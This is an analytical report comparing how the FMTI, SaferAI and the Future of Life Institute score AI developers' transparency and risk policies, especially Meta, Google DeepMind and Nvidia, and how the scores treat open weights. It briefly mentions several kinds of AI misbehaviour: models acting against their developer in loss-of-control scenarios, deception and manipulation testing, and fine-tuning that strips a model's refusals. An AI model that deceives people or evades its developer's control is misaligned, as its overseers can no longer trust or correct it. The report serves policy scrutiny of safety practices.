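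Meta earned three of these four points, partly because it had released the weights. Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters and study its architecture, so an open developer has little reason to conceal them. Google can keep Gemini's size secret because it has not released that model's weights.

Google did no better than Meta on the risk indicators, earning one point for listing the risks it had considered. It named no outside parties hired to evaluate those risks, and it didn't earn the point for publishing its risk test results at release. Timing may partly explain this. Stanford HAI reports that Google was late in publishing Gemini 2.5's model card and technical report, and that British lawmakers questioned whether it had broken public commitments to release them. On mitigations, Google earned two of five points, for listing its post-training measures and describing how it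 protects the weights from theft. It did not connect the measures to particular risks or show how well they worked.

OpenAI scored six points lower than Google overall but did much better on risks, where it earned three of the five points, and mitigations, where it earned four of the five. OpenAI is more open than Google about whether its flagship model is dangerous, so a reader who compared only their totals would be misled on this question.

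Google's high score for release also calls for some caution. The team asked which stages the company had gone through in releasing the model. Google replied that its approach "may start with testing internally" before it moves on to trusted testers and a small share of users. This answer earned the point, although it describes Google's general practice and doesn't confirm that Google released Gemini 2.5 this way. The delay in publishing Gemini's documents didn't affect the release score, because none of the eight release indicators covers punctuality.

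### How the companies justify themselves

In an article, IBM Research advertises IBM's score as one of Granite's credentials, alongside a certificate from an AI auditor, and contrasts it with the falling scores of other technology companies. The article's title overstates the evidence. A score of 95 makes IBM a leader in disclosure, but the index doesn't measure how responsible a company is or how well its models resist attacks, which IBM also claims as a strength of Granite.

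Google acknowledged that it does not publish the information for 30 of the 100 indicators, and in several cases explained why. It argued that details of its training data could help people corrupt that data, that no standard method exists for reporting environmental impact, and that a model's total cost is highly confidential. It said it supports the method for measuring computing power used by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it helped to found, but does not publish the result. According to Google, competitors could combine that figure with the parameter count and a summary of the training data to learn about its approach, and attackers could use the same information to help reverse-engineer the model.

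The commercial part of this argument is credible, since Google's competitors would like to know how much computing power Gemini took. The security part is weaker, because the team asks only for a total rounded to one significant figure, which reveals very little about how to build or attack a model. Google doesn't explain how an attacker would use it.

Anthropic gave the same answer for 27 indicators, saying the information is proprietary. Meta gave hardly any reasons. When the team asked how much computing power and time the model needs to produce answers, Meta replied that anyone could measure this because the weights are public. That is true, and an advantage of open models, but it leaves the measuring to outsiders, and Meta earned no point for it.

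### Whether the Index has changed what companies publish

The strongest evidence that the Index affects companies is that their 2024 reports disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Every company also scored in 2023 published something new, and Writer and AI21 Labs earned about half of their points from new information. Some companies set up internal procedures for answering the questions. The new information varied in value. Several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used, while others earned points by clarifying that they had not used human labour to create data.

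Many of these disclosures were about particular models, and the companies did not repeat them when they released new ones. AI21 Labs disclosed its energy use and carbon emissions in 2024, but in 2025 wrote only that its suppliers of computing power have sustainability programmes. For the 2024 edition, OpenAI described how it uses reviewers and automated classifiers to find people who misuse its models, and how it warns, suspends or bans them, but it disclosed far less about enforcement for o3. Mistral's flagship was an open model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025, and the company's score fell by 37 points.

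Six companies appear in all three editions. Since 2023, AI21 Labs has gained 41 points, Amazon 27, Anthropic 10 and Google 1, while OpenAI has lost 13 and Meta 23. These figures are imprecise because the method changed between editions, but they show no sign of a common effect on all six companies. AI21 Labs and Amazon, which gained the most, had the most room to improve because they started with the lowest scores, 25 and 12.

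Eight of the 13 companies, including IBM but not Meta, now describe how they protect their model weights from theft. Wan and colleagues say that some did so for the first time because of the 2025 edition of the Index. They contrast this with research by Wang and colleagues, who found that 11 of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration to secure their models had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. The comparison is rough because the two groups of companies are not the same.

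## SaferAI's scores for written risk policies, including Meta's and Nvidia's

A company earns one FMTI point for disclosing the risk thresholds that affect its decisions, however high or low they are. SaferAI's researchers read the company's whole safety framework and score how much the company commits to in it. In their December 2025 paper, Meta scored 21% and Nvidia 16%, and the highest score among the 12 companies was 34%.

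### From 65 criteria to one percentage

Stelling and colleagues score each framework on 65 criteria in four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers how a company finds risks and works out how they could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which test results trigger action. Risk treatment covers its safeguards and how it checks them. Risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who audits.

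The criteria follow a risk management model that SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, and others adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that fully followed this model would state, for each kind of danger, how severe a harm it will accept and at what probability. It would then set its if-then rules to keep the risk below that limit.

Scorers choose from 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. A company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 25% for limited information, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% only for an exemplary one. A firm commitment earns more than a statement that the company "may consider" something. On some criteria, a company can earn full marks in another way, such as by having outsiders carry out a thorough evaluation instead of doing it internally.

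One researcher proposed the scores for three of the dimensions, and another proposed those for governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores. This is a weaker check than the FMTI's, in which two people score everything independently, because a reviewer who has seen a proposed score is probably more inclined to accept it. But SaferAI publishes a reason for each score, with quotations from the framework, so anyone can dispute the score.

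The Future of Life Institute, which uses SaferAI's criteria in its own index, has published the July 2025 governance scores together with their weights. They show how the percentages add up. Under "decision-making", Meta scored as follows:

| Criterion | Weight | Meta's score |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is clearly responsible for each key risk | 25% | 10% |
| A management committee on risk meets regularly | 25% | 25% |
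| The company has a protocol for go/no-go decisions | 25% | 75% |
| The company has a procedure for escalating incidents | 25% | 10% |

With equal weights, the result is the plain average, (10 + 25 + 75 + 10) / 4 = 30%. Decision-making is one of six topics in governance, and these do not all have the same weight:

| Governance topic | Weight | Meta's score | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | 30% | 7.5 |
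| Advice and challenge | 20% | 21% | 4.2 |
| Audit | 20% | 5% | 1.0 |
| Oversight | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| Culture | 10% | 3% | 0.3 |
| Transparency | 5% | 33% | 1.65 |

The points add up to 14.65, which rounds to Meta's governance score of 15%. Governance is a quarter of the total score, so it contributed just under four of Meta's 22 points that month.

No single governance criterion is worth more than 2.5 points of the overall score. Meta's protocol for go/no-go decisions, the strongest part of its governance, added about 1.2. A company that lacks a board risk committee, or any internal audit of its risk management, therefore loses very few points relative to its competitors.

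### The scores in 2025

In July 2025, SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Meta had improved from 14% a year earlier, according to MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025), while Anthropic and Google DeepMind had lost points since the first round in October 2024.

These changes are hard to interpret because SaferAI had also changed which documents it reviewed. In 2024, it considered all of a company's public documents, including research papers and model cards. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that by July 2025 SaferAI was reviewing companies' safety frameworks. The researchers give three reasons for the narrower scope: a framework is a lasting commitment, whereas a research paper may describe something the company tried once; large companies publish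 far more than small ones; and model cards vary too much in detail to compare. Google DeepMind, which publishes a great deal of research, probably lost credit through the change without changing its practices.

The December paper extended the ratings to all 12 companies that had kept their promise to publish a framework. Seven of the 12 are American companies that release the weights of at least one model:

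| Company | Risk identification | Analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
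| Median of all 12 | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

A few of these figures differ by a point or more elsewhere in the paper. The scores for individual criteria are more informative than the totals. Microsoft does well on risk treatment because it ties specific security measures to how capable a model is, but it shares the lowest score on risk identification. xAI scores 5% on risk treatment, partly because it states only that it has appropriate standards in place in its security section.

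The researchers deliberately set a standard that no AI company meets, based on industries with decades of practice, so Meta's score of 21% doesn't mean that it takes a fifth of the precautions it should. To show what is achievable now, they combined the best score any company earned on each criterion. A company that copied the practices behind those scores would get 54%, three times the median.

That figure is probably a little too high. If the scorers were slightly generous to some companies and slightly harsh to others, taking the highest score each time would favor the generous scores. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that has the highest score on several governance criteria, including 90% each for its management risk committee and its external audits. But the gap between 54% and 18% is much too wide for these effects to explain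 fully, and at least one competitor has already publicly made each of the missing commitments.

### Why Meta scored higher than Google DeepMind

Meta starts its framework with the disasters it wants to prevent. These include a takeover of a well-protected corporate network and widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. For each one, Meta sketches how someone might use a model to cause it and which abilities the model would need. For the network attack, one such ability is reliably solving complex hacking challenges at a professional level.

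SaferAI gave Meta 75% for describing outcomes it considers unacceptable, the highest score on that criterion. Google DeepMind got 10% because it doesn't define the "heightened risk of severe harm" it refers to. Meta also scored highest, at 41%, on working out how a risk could lead to harm. It scored highest on looking for new risks after release too, because it holds periodic exercises with experts and commits to designing new tests for any new scenario they identify.

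Google DeepMind scored higher on safeguards. It ties its security requirements to a published scale from the research organisation RAND and explains why each level fits the danger. It also describes its protections against misuse in more detail than Meta does. It lost points for hedging, for example by writing that its safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary" after release, which leaves the company free to do nothing.

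This difference in wording is real, but it gave Meta only a tiny lead in the December paper, and in practice the two companies are level. Averaging the rounded scores for the four dimensions gives 21.25% for Meta and 20.5% for Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's score for having a body outside the board to oversee decisions fell from 50% in July to 10% in December. At the July weights, that change alone lowered its overall score by a full percentage point, which is more than Meta's lead. Either Google had revised its text or the scorers had become stricter.

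Meta's framework promises to reduce risk to "moderate" levels without explaining what moderate means, and its description of security measures earned 10%. Its promise to stop development applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios, so it wouldn't apply if criminals could already do the same damage with existing tools. SaferAI gave this promise 50%, which tied for the highest score of the 12.

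### What Nvidia's framework covers and omits

*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia assesses AI products of all kinds, from software that monitors stock in shops to general-purpose models. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that exceeds the most advanced existing ones, and states that Nvidia is not developing any. By this definition, a model that only equals the best existing one isn't a frontier model, so Nvidia could publish a series of capable Nemotron models without the passages on frontier models ever applying.

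In a preliminary assessment, Nvidia rates a product's intended use, abilities and autonomy from 1 to 5, and the highest rating sets its risk level. Text generation puts a model at level 2, use in healthcare at level 3, use in defence at level 4, and a wide variety of undefined abilities at level 5. A detailed assessment then needs approval from the head of the business unit at level 4, or from an independent committee at level 5.

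For the detailed assessment, Nvidia gives each hazard a score between 1 and 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4, and each of the other four terms is 0.5, 1 or 2. A frequent hazard that is permanent, sudden, hidden and random gets the maximum, 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64. The formula measures severity by adding duration and speed of onset. It doesn't count victims, so a permanent, instantaneous harm would get the full 4 for severity whether it affected ten people or ten million. That is a strange way to measure catastrophic risk, although it may work well enough for comparing faults in ordinary products.

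In the document's example of a model that can spread disinformation, the risk score starts at 49 and falls to 5 after Nvidia blocks toxic prompts, limits the number of requests and adds a hidden watermark to the output. The formula can't produce 49 with the published values (the nearest possible scores are 48 and 64), so the numbers are presumably only illustrative.

A bigger problem for open-weight models is that Nvidia can block prompts and limit requests only on its own servers. Someone who runs a downloaded copy can usually leave out the watermark too, so the risk in the example would rise back towards 49.

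Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that there are fewer ways to reduce the risk of a downloadable model. But Nvidia's framework specifies no test result at which the company would withhold the weights. If a model shows the abilities of a frontier model before release, Nvidia will at first restrict the weights to essential staff. It will also limit unsafe retraining in its own tool, NeMo Customizer, but users can retrain a downloaded model with other software. As a last resort, Nvidia considers removing a model from the market or deleting it, but neither step affects copies that people already have.

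Nvidia's framework lists four hazards of frontier models: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. It doesn't list loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions and the developer can't stop it, although it does treat autonomy as a risk factor.

Nvidia commits to running Garak, its scanner for known weaknesses in language models, as a top priority before release, and names a public benchmark for hazardous knowledge. Some of its other testing ideas are only suggestions, such as repurposing a chemistry dataset to check whether a model can generate toxic compounds.

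Nvidia's best scores were in governance, where it got 75% each for tracking risks, running safety drills and making risk part of engineers' daily work. These practices are typical of a large company with many products to keep safe, and SaferAI gave Nvidia points for them even though Nvidia doesn't link them to any threshold for dangerous abilities. Nvidia's total was low despite its familiarity with SaferAI's criteria; its document twice cites an earlier SaferAI proposal for rating how companies manage risk.

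### How the criteria treat open weights

SaferAI applies the same 65 criteria to every company, whether or not it publishes weights. Some criteria reward protections that no longer work once a model's weights are released. Amazon has the highest score for containment measures, 74%, after describing its security over nearly three pages, down to the encryption standards. That security helps protect its closed Nova models but not Ergo, whose weights are now public.

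Containment still matters before an open-weight developer publishes a model, and for any model it decides not to release. Meta's framework allows only a small number of experts to access a model that reaches the critical level. SaferAI gave Meta 75% for setting such security requirements but only 10% for describing the measures that would enforce them.

SaferAI also gives credit for safeguards against misuse that developers can't fully apply to downloaded models. OpenAI got 75%, the highest score, for naming three goals for its safeguards: resisting attempts to trick the model, detecting harmful use, and restricting access to vetted users. Only the first can still apply to downloaded copies of gpt-oss. Google DeepMind got the highest score for monitoring whether safeguards still work after release, but the developer of an open model can use what it learns from such monitoring only to improve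 the next version.

Some other criteria matter more for open models than for closed ones, because so much depends on testing before release. One is whether a company's tests allow for improvements outsiders could make to a model after its initial training. Microsoft tied for the highest score, 50%, for promising to retest its models at least every six months to account for retraining and new tools. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. Another criterion is whether testers try as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as a real attacker would. Five companies scored 0% on that one.

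SaferAI gives policies credit for assessing risk before release. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each got 75% for their protocols for deciding whether to go ahead with a model. But a policy can earn credit even if its assessment doesn't suit an open release. According to Stelling and colleagues, Meta commits to stress-testing its safeguards only for models "not being considered for external release". That excludes the models whose weights it plans to publish, yet Meta still got 25% on that criterion, and no company scored higher.

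No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse. For a closed model, such a standard might be that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around its refusals succeed. The developer of an open model would need a different standard, such as a limit on how much the model can help with a weapon after testers acting as attackers have spent a set amount of effort retraining it. A company could publish that standard and the test results alongside the weights.

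### Whether companies do what they have written

The main objection to SaferAI's scores is that a well-written policy may not reflect what a company does. Stelling and colleagues accept much of this. The scores would be too low for a cautious company that writes little and too high for a careless one that writes well. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card despite committing to share its test results. The scores also measure whether a policy describes a process, not how good the process is. A company can earn credit for setting a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model in time, or for hiring an auditor who lacks the necessary expertise.

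Companies' past behaviour supports the objection. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a review of research on AI risks, notes that many of the measures in these frameworks are voluntary. It cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights.

The researchers reply that their criteria cover practices a company ought to document publicly. If a company's framework describes inadequate risk management, outsiders have no good reason to assume that its private practices are better. This is a fair answer on accountability, but it doesn't show that a company with a low score is taking more risk.

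The objection also weakens high scores more than low ones, because a company can break the promises that earned it a high score. A low score shows that the promises are missing or vague, whatever the company does internally. Every American open-weight developer in the ratings got 33% or less, so the main finding about them, that they have committed to little, still holds.

Companies can also change a promise before it becomes inconvenient. xAI's draft framework set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final version, published that August, omitted the thresholds.

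METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared published safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed conditions for halting development among the elements they share. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as they approach their limits, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. SaferAI's 2025 scores for these pledges may therefore be higher than the companies' current policies would earn.

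Laws in California and the European Union have given the frameworks more force. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish one, including for models they use only internally, and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must submit a framework to the AI Office if they sign the AI Act's Code of Practice.

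A law that fines companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. SaferAI encourages firm, specific commitments by giving them higher scores, but a low score causes a company some embarrassment, while a violation could cost it $1 million. Meta would be hard to prosecute for failing to reduce a risk to a "moderate" level, since it never defined the term. If Meta had promised that a model would refuse 99% of dangerous requests, a regulator could test whether it did.

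## The Future of Life Institute's expert grades for Meta and Google DeepMind

In the Summer 2026 edition of the FLI Index, a panel of experts gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+. No company got higher than a C+. The panel grades each company as a whole, including the tests it has run on its models, the harm its products have caused and what its leaders say in public, while SaferAI's researchers score only what a company has written in its safety framework.

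### How evidence becomes a grade

Staff at the Future of Life Institute first collect evidence on 37 indicators, drawing on model cards, research papers, benchmark results and press reports. In April 2026 they also sent the nine companies a 35-question survey, and five answered, including Meta and Google DeepMind. The staff arrange the evidence in "grading sheets", which set the companies side by side and explain why each indicator matters.

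| Domain | Indicators | What the domain covers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests of the flagship model for dangerous abilities, by the company and by outsiders |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, protection of safeguards, watermarks, privacy, incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | The company's written risk policy, judged by criteria taken from SaferAI |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
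| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure and protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Technical documents, voluntary commitments, incident reports, public messaging, lobbying |

Seven experts in AI research and policy then grade the companies. They give each company one grade per domain, not per indicator, and not every expert grades every domain. The sheets describe each letter grade. In risk assessment, for example, a C means partial assessments with little external input, and a D means fragmented assessments with no external review. The institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so reviewers can disagree about how much a bug bounty matters.

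The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, counting an A as 4, a B as 3 and so on, and adding 0.3 for a plus or subtracting 0.3 for a minus. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores. The published letter grades appear to be rounded down. Anthropic's 2.66 is listed as a C+ (2.3), although it is much closer to a B- (2.7). Meta's 1.32 is just above the 1.3 needed for a D+.

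Every domain counts for a sixth of the total, so the four governance indicators together count as much as the ten on information sharing. The institute keeps individual grades confidential and doesn't publish how far the reviewers disagreed. If three reviewers graded a domain and one changed a D to a C, the company's overall score would rise by (1/3)/6, or about 0.06. Differences of a few hundredths between companies or editions are therefore too small to be meaningful.

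### The grades over four editions

| Edition | Companies | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 6 | F | D+ (1.55) |
| Summer 2025 | 7 | D (1.06) | C- (1.76) |
| Winter 2025 | 8 | D (1.10) | C (2.08) |
| Summer 2026 | 9 | D+ (1.32) | C (2.01) |

The institute publishes the index twice a year. In August 2026, its website listed the Summer 2026 edition, released in July, as the latest.

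Both companies have improved since 2024, and Google DeepMind has stayed well ahead. The last two editions are the easiest to compare, because 35 of the 37 indicators in the summer edition also appeared in the winter one. The two new indicators, on major incidents and military use, are both in the current harms domain. The domain grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) show where each company gained or lost:

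| Domain | Meta, Winter 2025 | Meta, Summer 2026 | Google DeepMind, Winter 2025 | Google DeepMind, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | D+ | D- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | C- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | F | F | D | D |
| Governance and accountability | D | D+ | C- | C- |
| Information sharing | D- | D+ | C | B- |

Google DeepMind's overall score barely changed. The reviewers credited the company for adding manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of models to its framework. But they objected to its weakened pledge to pause, and found that no body inside the company clearly has the power to stop a release against its executives' wishes.

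One figure behind Google's C for current harms is questionable. The grading sheet gives Gemini 3.1 Pro an average of 0.87 on HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark of five tests, but Gemini scored 0.00 on the test for social discrimination. The average of all five results is 0.70, so the published figure seems to leave out the zero. That may be reasonable, since this test accepts only exact answers and Gemini may have replied in the wrong format. But the staff didn't explain the omission in the sheet for the reviewers.

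### Why Meta rose from sixth to fourth

Meta would have reached fourth place even without improving its score. In Winter 2025 it was sixth with 1.10, just behind xAI with 1.17 and Z.ai, a Chinese company, with 1.12. By Summer 2026, xAI had fallen to 0.65 and Z.ai to 0.88, so a score of 1.10 would have been enough to pass both. Meta's score rose by a modest 0.22, and it is still 0.69 behind third-place Google DeepMind.

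The clearest reason for the gain is the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which Meta published in April 2026 as version 2 of its policy. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, and names specific catastrophic outcomes for each. Meta rates a model's risk as "moderate or lower", "high" or "critical". The risk is high if releasing the model could contribute substantially to one of these outcomes. It is critical if merely continuing to develop the model could do so, or if releasing it would uniquely enable a catastrophe that Meta can't prevent in the planned setting.

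That last condition is important for open weights. Meta's framework distinguishes several kinds of deployment, including closed and open release, and fewer safeguards remain in place after an open release. The same model could therefore be acceptable as a closed product but critical as a download. Whether the rule works depends on how Meta measures the risk. For cyberattacks, Meta sets benchmark results that trigger further testing, but it discloses no thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

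The reviewers praised Meta's "strong threat modeling", its analysis of how someone could use a model to cause a disaster. They criticised its undisclosed thresholds, the board's lack of power over releases, and a narrow definition of which risks count. Meta considers only outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, impossible to bring about in that form without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Attacks of an existing type might fail the third condition, even if a model made them much cheaper and led to many more of them.

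Meta also did more testing. It gave Muse Spark, the model the panel considered, up to 30 attempts at each hacking challenge, and tested biological and chemical knowledge on a version without trained refusals. Eight outside organisations took part in the testing or advised on it, including Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. Meta told the institute that the external tests finished before it used the model widely inside the company. OpenAI's external tests finished only after broad internal use.

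Given this evidence, Meta's D+ for risk assessment looks harsh. The institute says a company with no external review gets a D, and one with a little external input gets a C. The reviewers faulted Meta for not testing whether Muse Spark manipulates people. They also regretted that no company had commissioned an independent audit of its safety evaluations, or run trials comparing how well people carry out dangerous tasks with and without its flagship model. But those last two gaps also apply to Google DeepMind, which got a C+. Meta left it unclear whether its outside testers had financial ties to the company or could publish freely, but Google pays its testers and has the final say over what its model cards report.

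Bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, are a weaker explanation for Meta's rise. The Future of Life Institute's summary of Meta's progress lists bounties that "cover catastrophic risk factors", but the grading sheet describes a programme limited to privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data from Meta AI. The programme pays between $500 and $30,000, and Meta had not updated it since releasing Muse Spark. By contrast, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single method of getting GPT-5.5 to answer five dangerous biology questions.

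Answering the survey probably also helped Meta, which used it to describe the access it gives outside testers. Meta is also one of two companies that supplied details of their whistleblowing arrangements without publishing a full policy. Taking part in the survey is itself an indicator under information sharing. Cumming (2025) reported on the institute's behalf, in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, that five companies had answered the Winter 2025 survey. The survey explains part of Meta's rise only if Meta was not one of those five.

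Meta's largest gain was in information sharing, from D- to D+. The reviewers still called its disclosure record weak and its stance towards safety regulation adversarial, but they noted that it took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change of leadership. In governance, they found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that forbids a critic from disparaging it.

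Meta's grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-, which offset some of these gains. One reviewer pointed to a New Mexico jury that had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children. Court filings in the same case alleged that Mark Zuckerberg had approved letting minors use romantic and sexual chatbots. Meta called this portrayal inaccurate. The case raises serious questions about the company, but a verdict about its platforms is very little evidence about the safety of its AI models, and no evidence about the effects of releasing weights.

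### The model behind Meta's grade

Meta's flagship for the Summer 2026 edition was Muse Spark, a closed-weight model. In the sheet on fine-tuning, the staff describe its weights as "protected" and mention Llama 4 only as an earlier open release. Meta was still an open-weight developer because anyone could download Llama 4, but the better testing that helped its grade was done on a closed model.

The grading sheets are not entirely consistent on this point. In the privacy sheet, the staff appear to have answered "Yes" to whether people can run Meta's frontier model on their own machines. That was true of Llama 4, so the entry is probably left over from an earlier edition. A reviewer who relied on it could have given Meta credit for an open flagship it no longer had.

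Closing the model also left the panel with less evidence. Four of the nine indicators on current harms are collections of safety benchmarks, and the sheets list no Muse Spark results for any of them. They list results for all eight other companies, including those with closed models, so closed weights alone can't be the reason. If the weights had been open, though, any laboratory with enough computing power could have run the tests without asking Meta. The reviewers had to grade Meta's current harms mainly on its policies and its record of incidents.

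Meta's own tests of Muse Spark show that a model's risk can depend heavily on how it is released. Meta put the model without safeguards in its "high" category for chemical and biological risks, because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help someone carry out an attack. It judged the risk remaining after safeguards to be "moderate or lower" and released the model as a closed product. Some of those safeguards would probably not have survived an open release.

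The panel has never graded Muse Spark Open, which Meta released four months after the institute stopped collecting evidence. Readers therefore can't tell from Meta's D+ for risk assessment whether the company tested the open model adequately, or whether the extra safety training it describes in the model card reduces the biological risk enough.

### Whether open release costs a company marks

The indicator most relevant to open weights is "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning." Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, which can remove its refusals. The staff distinguish fine-tuning on a company's own servers, where the company can keep its filters running and reject harmful training data, from fine-tuning of published weights, where users can disable every protection unless the model has some built-in resistance to tampering.

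In the sheet, the staff note that Meta protects its frontier weights and that the Llama models have "no tamper-resistant safeguards". They note that Google protects the Gemini weights, lets customers fine-tune some Gemini models with safeguards in place, and has released the weights of Gemma 4, a less capable model. The staff don't mention whether Gemma or OpenAI's gpt-oss resists tampering, yet they record that Llama, Grok 1 and several Chinese models lack such protection. This uneven treatment makes Google's and OpenAI's open models look slightly better than Meta's without evidence that they are.

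In practice, the indicator counts against open release, although there is no fixed deduction because reviewers choose how heavily to weigh each indicator. A company with an open flagship model can do well on it only by making its safeguards resistant to tampering, and the sheet lists no company as having done this. Closed companies need only avoid releasing anything. If a company publishes no information about fine-tuning or its model weights, the staff treat both as inaccessible to the public.

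The effect on the overall grade is probably small. If a reviewer weighted all nine current harms indicators equally, this one would count for a ninth of the domain, which is a sixth of the total. Raising the indicator from an F to an A would then add 4/54, or about 0.07 points. The grades in the domain also show no simple penalty for openness. Z.ai, which has released its flagship's weights, got a C-, while xAI, whose flagship is closed, got an F.

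There is a good case for the indicator because the domain partly covers how well safeguards resist attack, and a safeguard that anyone can remove gives little protection against a determined attacker. Without the indicator, safeguards that users can remove would earn the same credit as those they can't.

However, the indicator measures only whether people can remove the safeguards, not what the model could do without them. Closed weights also don't guarantee that a model has good safeguards to begin with. The closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.5 out of 100, where lower is better, on a test of whether models refuse hazardous questions about virology, so fine-tuning could hardly have made its score worse. Google may have other protections around the model that the test doesn't capture, and these would also affect whether someone could get dangerous answers.

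Open weights also have benefits. Hospitals can run a model without sending patients' records to another company, researchers can study how it works, and outsiders can check a developer's safety claims. The privacy indicator in the panel's sheets counts downloadable weights in a company's favour. Access for researchers may earn credit under existential safety, where one indicator covers support for outside safety research. Checks by outsiders count only in part, because the indicator on external testing covers tests that a company arranges before release, not those that anyone can run later on downloaded weights.

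A better indicator would grade open-weight developers on how dangerous their models are after a determined effort to retrain them. Companies could then earn a good grade either by building safeguards that last or by showing that the model does little harm without them. This would still make it harder to release a very capable model, but it would not penalize IBM for publishing a small one.

### What counts as information sharing

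Only two of the ten indicators on information sharing cover technical documents. One is about system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its model before a user types anything. The other is about behaviour specifications, which describe how the model should behave. Five indicators cover voluntary cooperation, two cover reports of incidents and warnings about extreme risks, and one covers the company's lobbying on AI safety laws.

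One of the five voluntary measures is signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Google signed it, but Meta refused in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the EU's AI Act.

Meta's refusal is relevant to safety because companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to use up-to-date methods for testing their models, to let qualified outsiders evaluate them in most cases, and to set measurable limits on acceptable risk. But a signature is a promise about future conduct, and the public learns nothing about a model from it. Meta could publish every test result that the code requires without signing it. It would still have to obey the AI Act, because the code is only one way of showing compliance.

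Another voluntary measure is harder to defend as a test of openness. The institute asks whether a company has endorsed its own October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company could disclose everything it knows about the risks of its models and still decline to sign because it believes a ban would be unworkable or would favour less careful competitors.

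The grades in this domain seem to depend heavily on factors other than disclosure. Neither Meta nor Google DeepMind publishes its system prompts or a behaviour specification, yet Google DeepMind got a B- and Meta a D+. xAI, which has released some of its system prompts, got a D. Google's lead over Meta must come from the other eight indicators. It is unclear which ones, because the reviewers also called Google "largely uncooperative on policy" and saw a gap between what Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, says about risk and how Google behaves.

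The domain's full name in the report, "Information Sharing and Public Messaging", describes it better. Meta's score of 31 from the FMTI is a better measure of how much the company reveals about its models than the D+, which doesn't measure the same thing.

However, the two disputed indicators can't explain Meta's low overall grade. With equal weights, each accounts for a tenth of one domain and a sixtieth of the total. Even if Meta had received an F on both, changing them to A's would add only 8/60, or about 0.13, to its score. Its total would rise from 1.32 to 1.45, which is still a D+ and fourth place.

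### Whether an advocacy group can grade fairly

The Future of Life Institute has strong views on the companies it rates. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes its chair, Max Tegmark, as saying that they are "sprinting toward a cliff". Critics can reasonably object that such an organisation will reward companies for agreeing with it. The statement on superintelligence is the clearest example, but the existential safety domain raises the same problem. A developer that thinks AI beyond human control is a remote prospect has little reason to publish a plan for it, and will get a poor grade without one.

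The institute responds that its staff don't award the grades. It chose the seven reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Most are university researchers, and the panel includes Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and Yi Zeng, who advises the United Nations on AI. The reviewers don't simply repeat the institute's priorities. One complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and ignore harms that are already killing people, and the panel criticised safety research that the leading companies are proud of.

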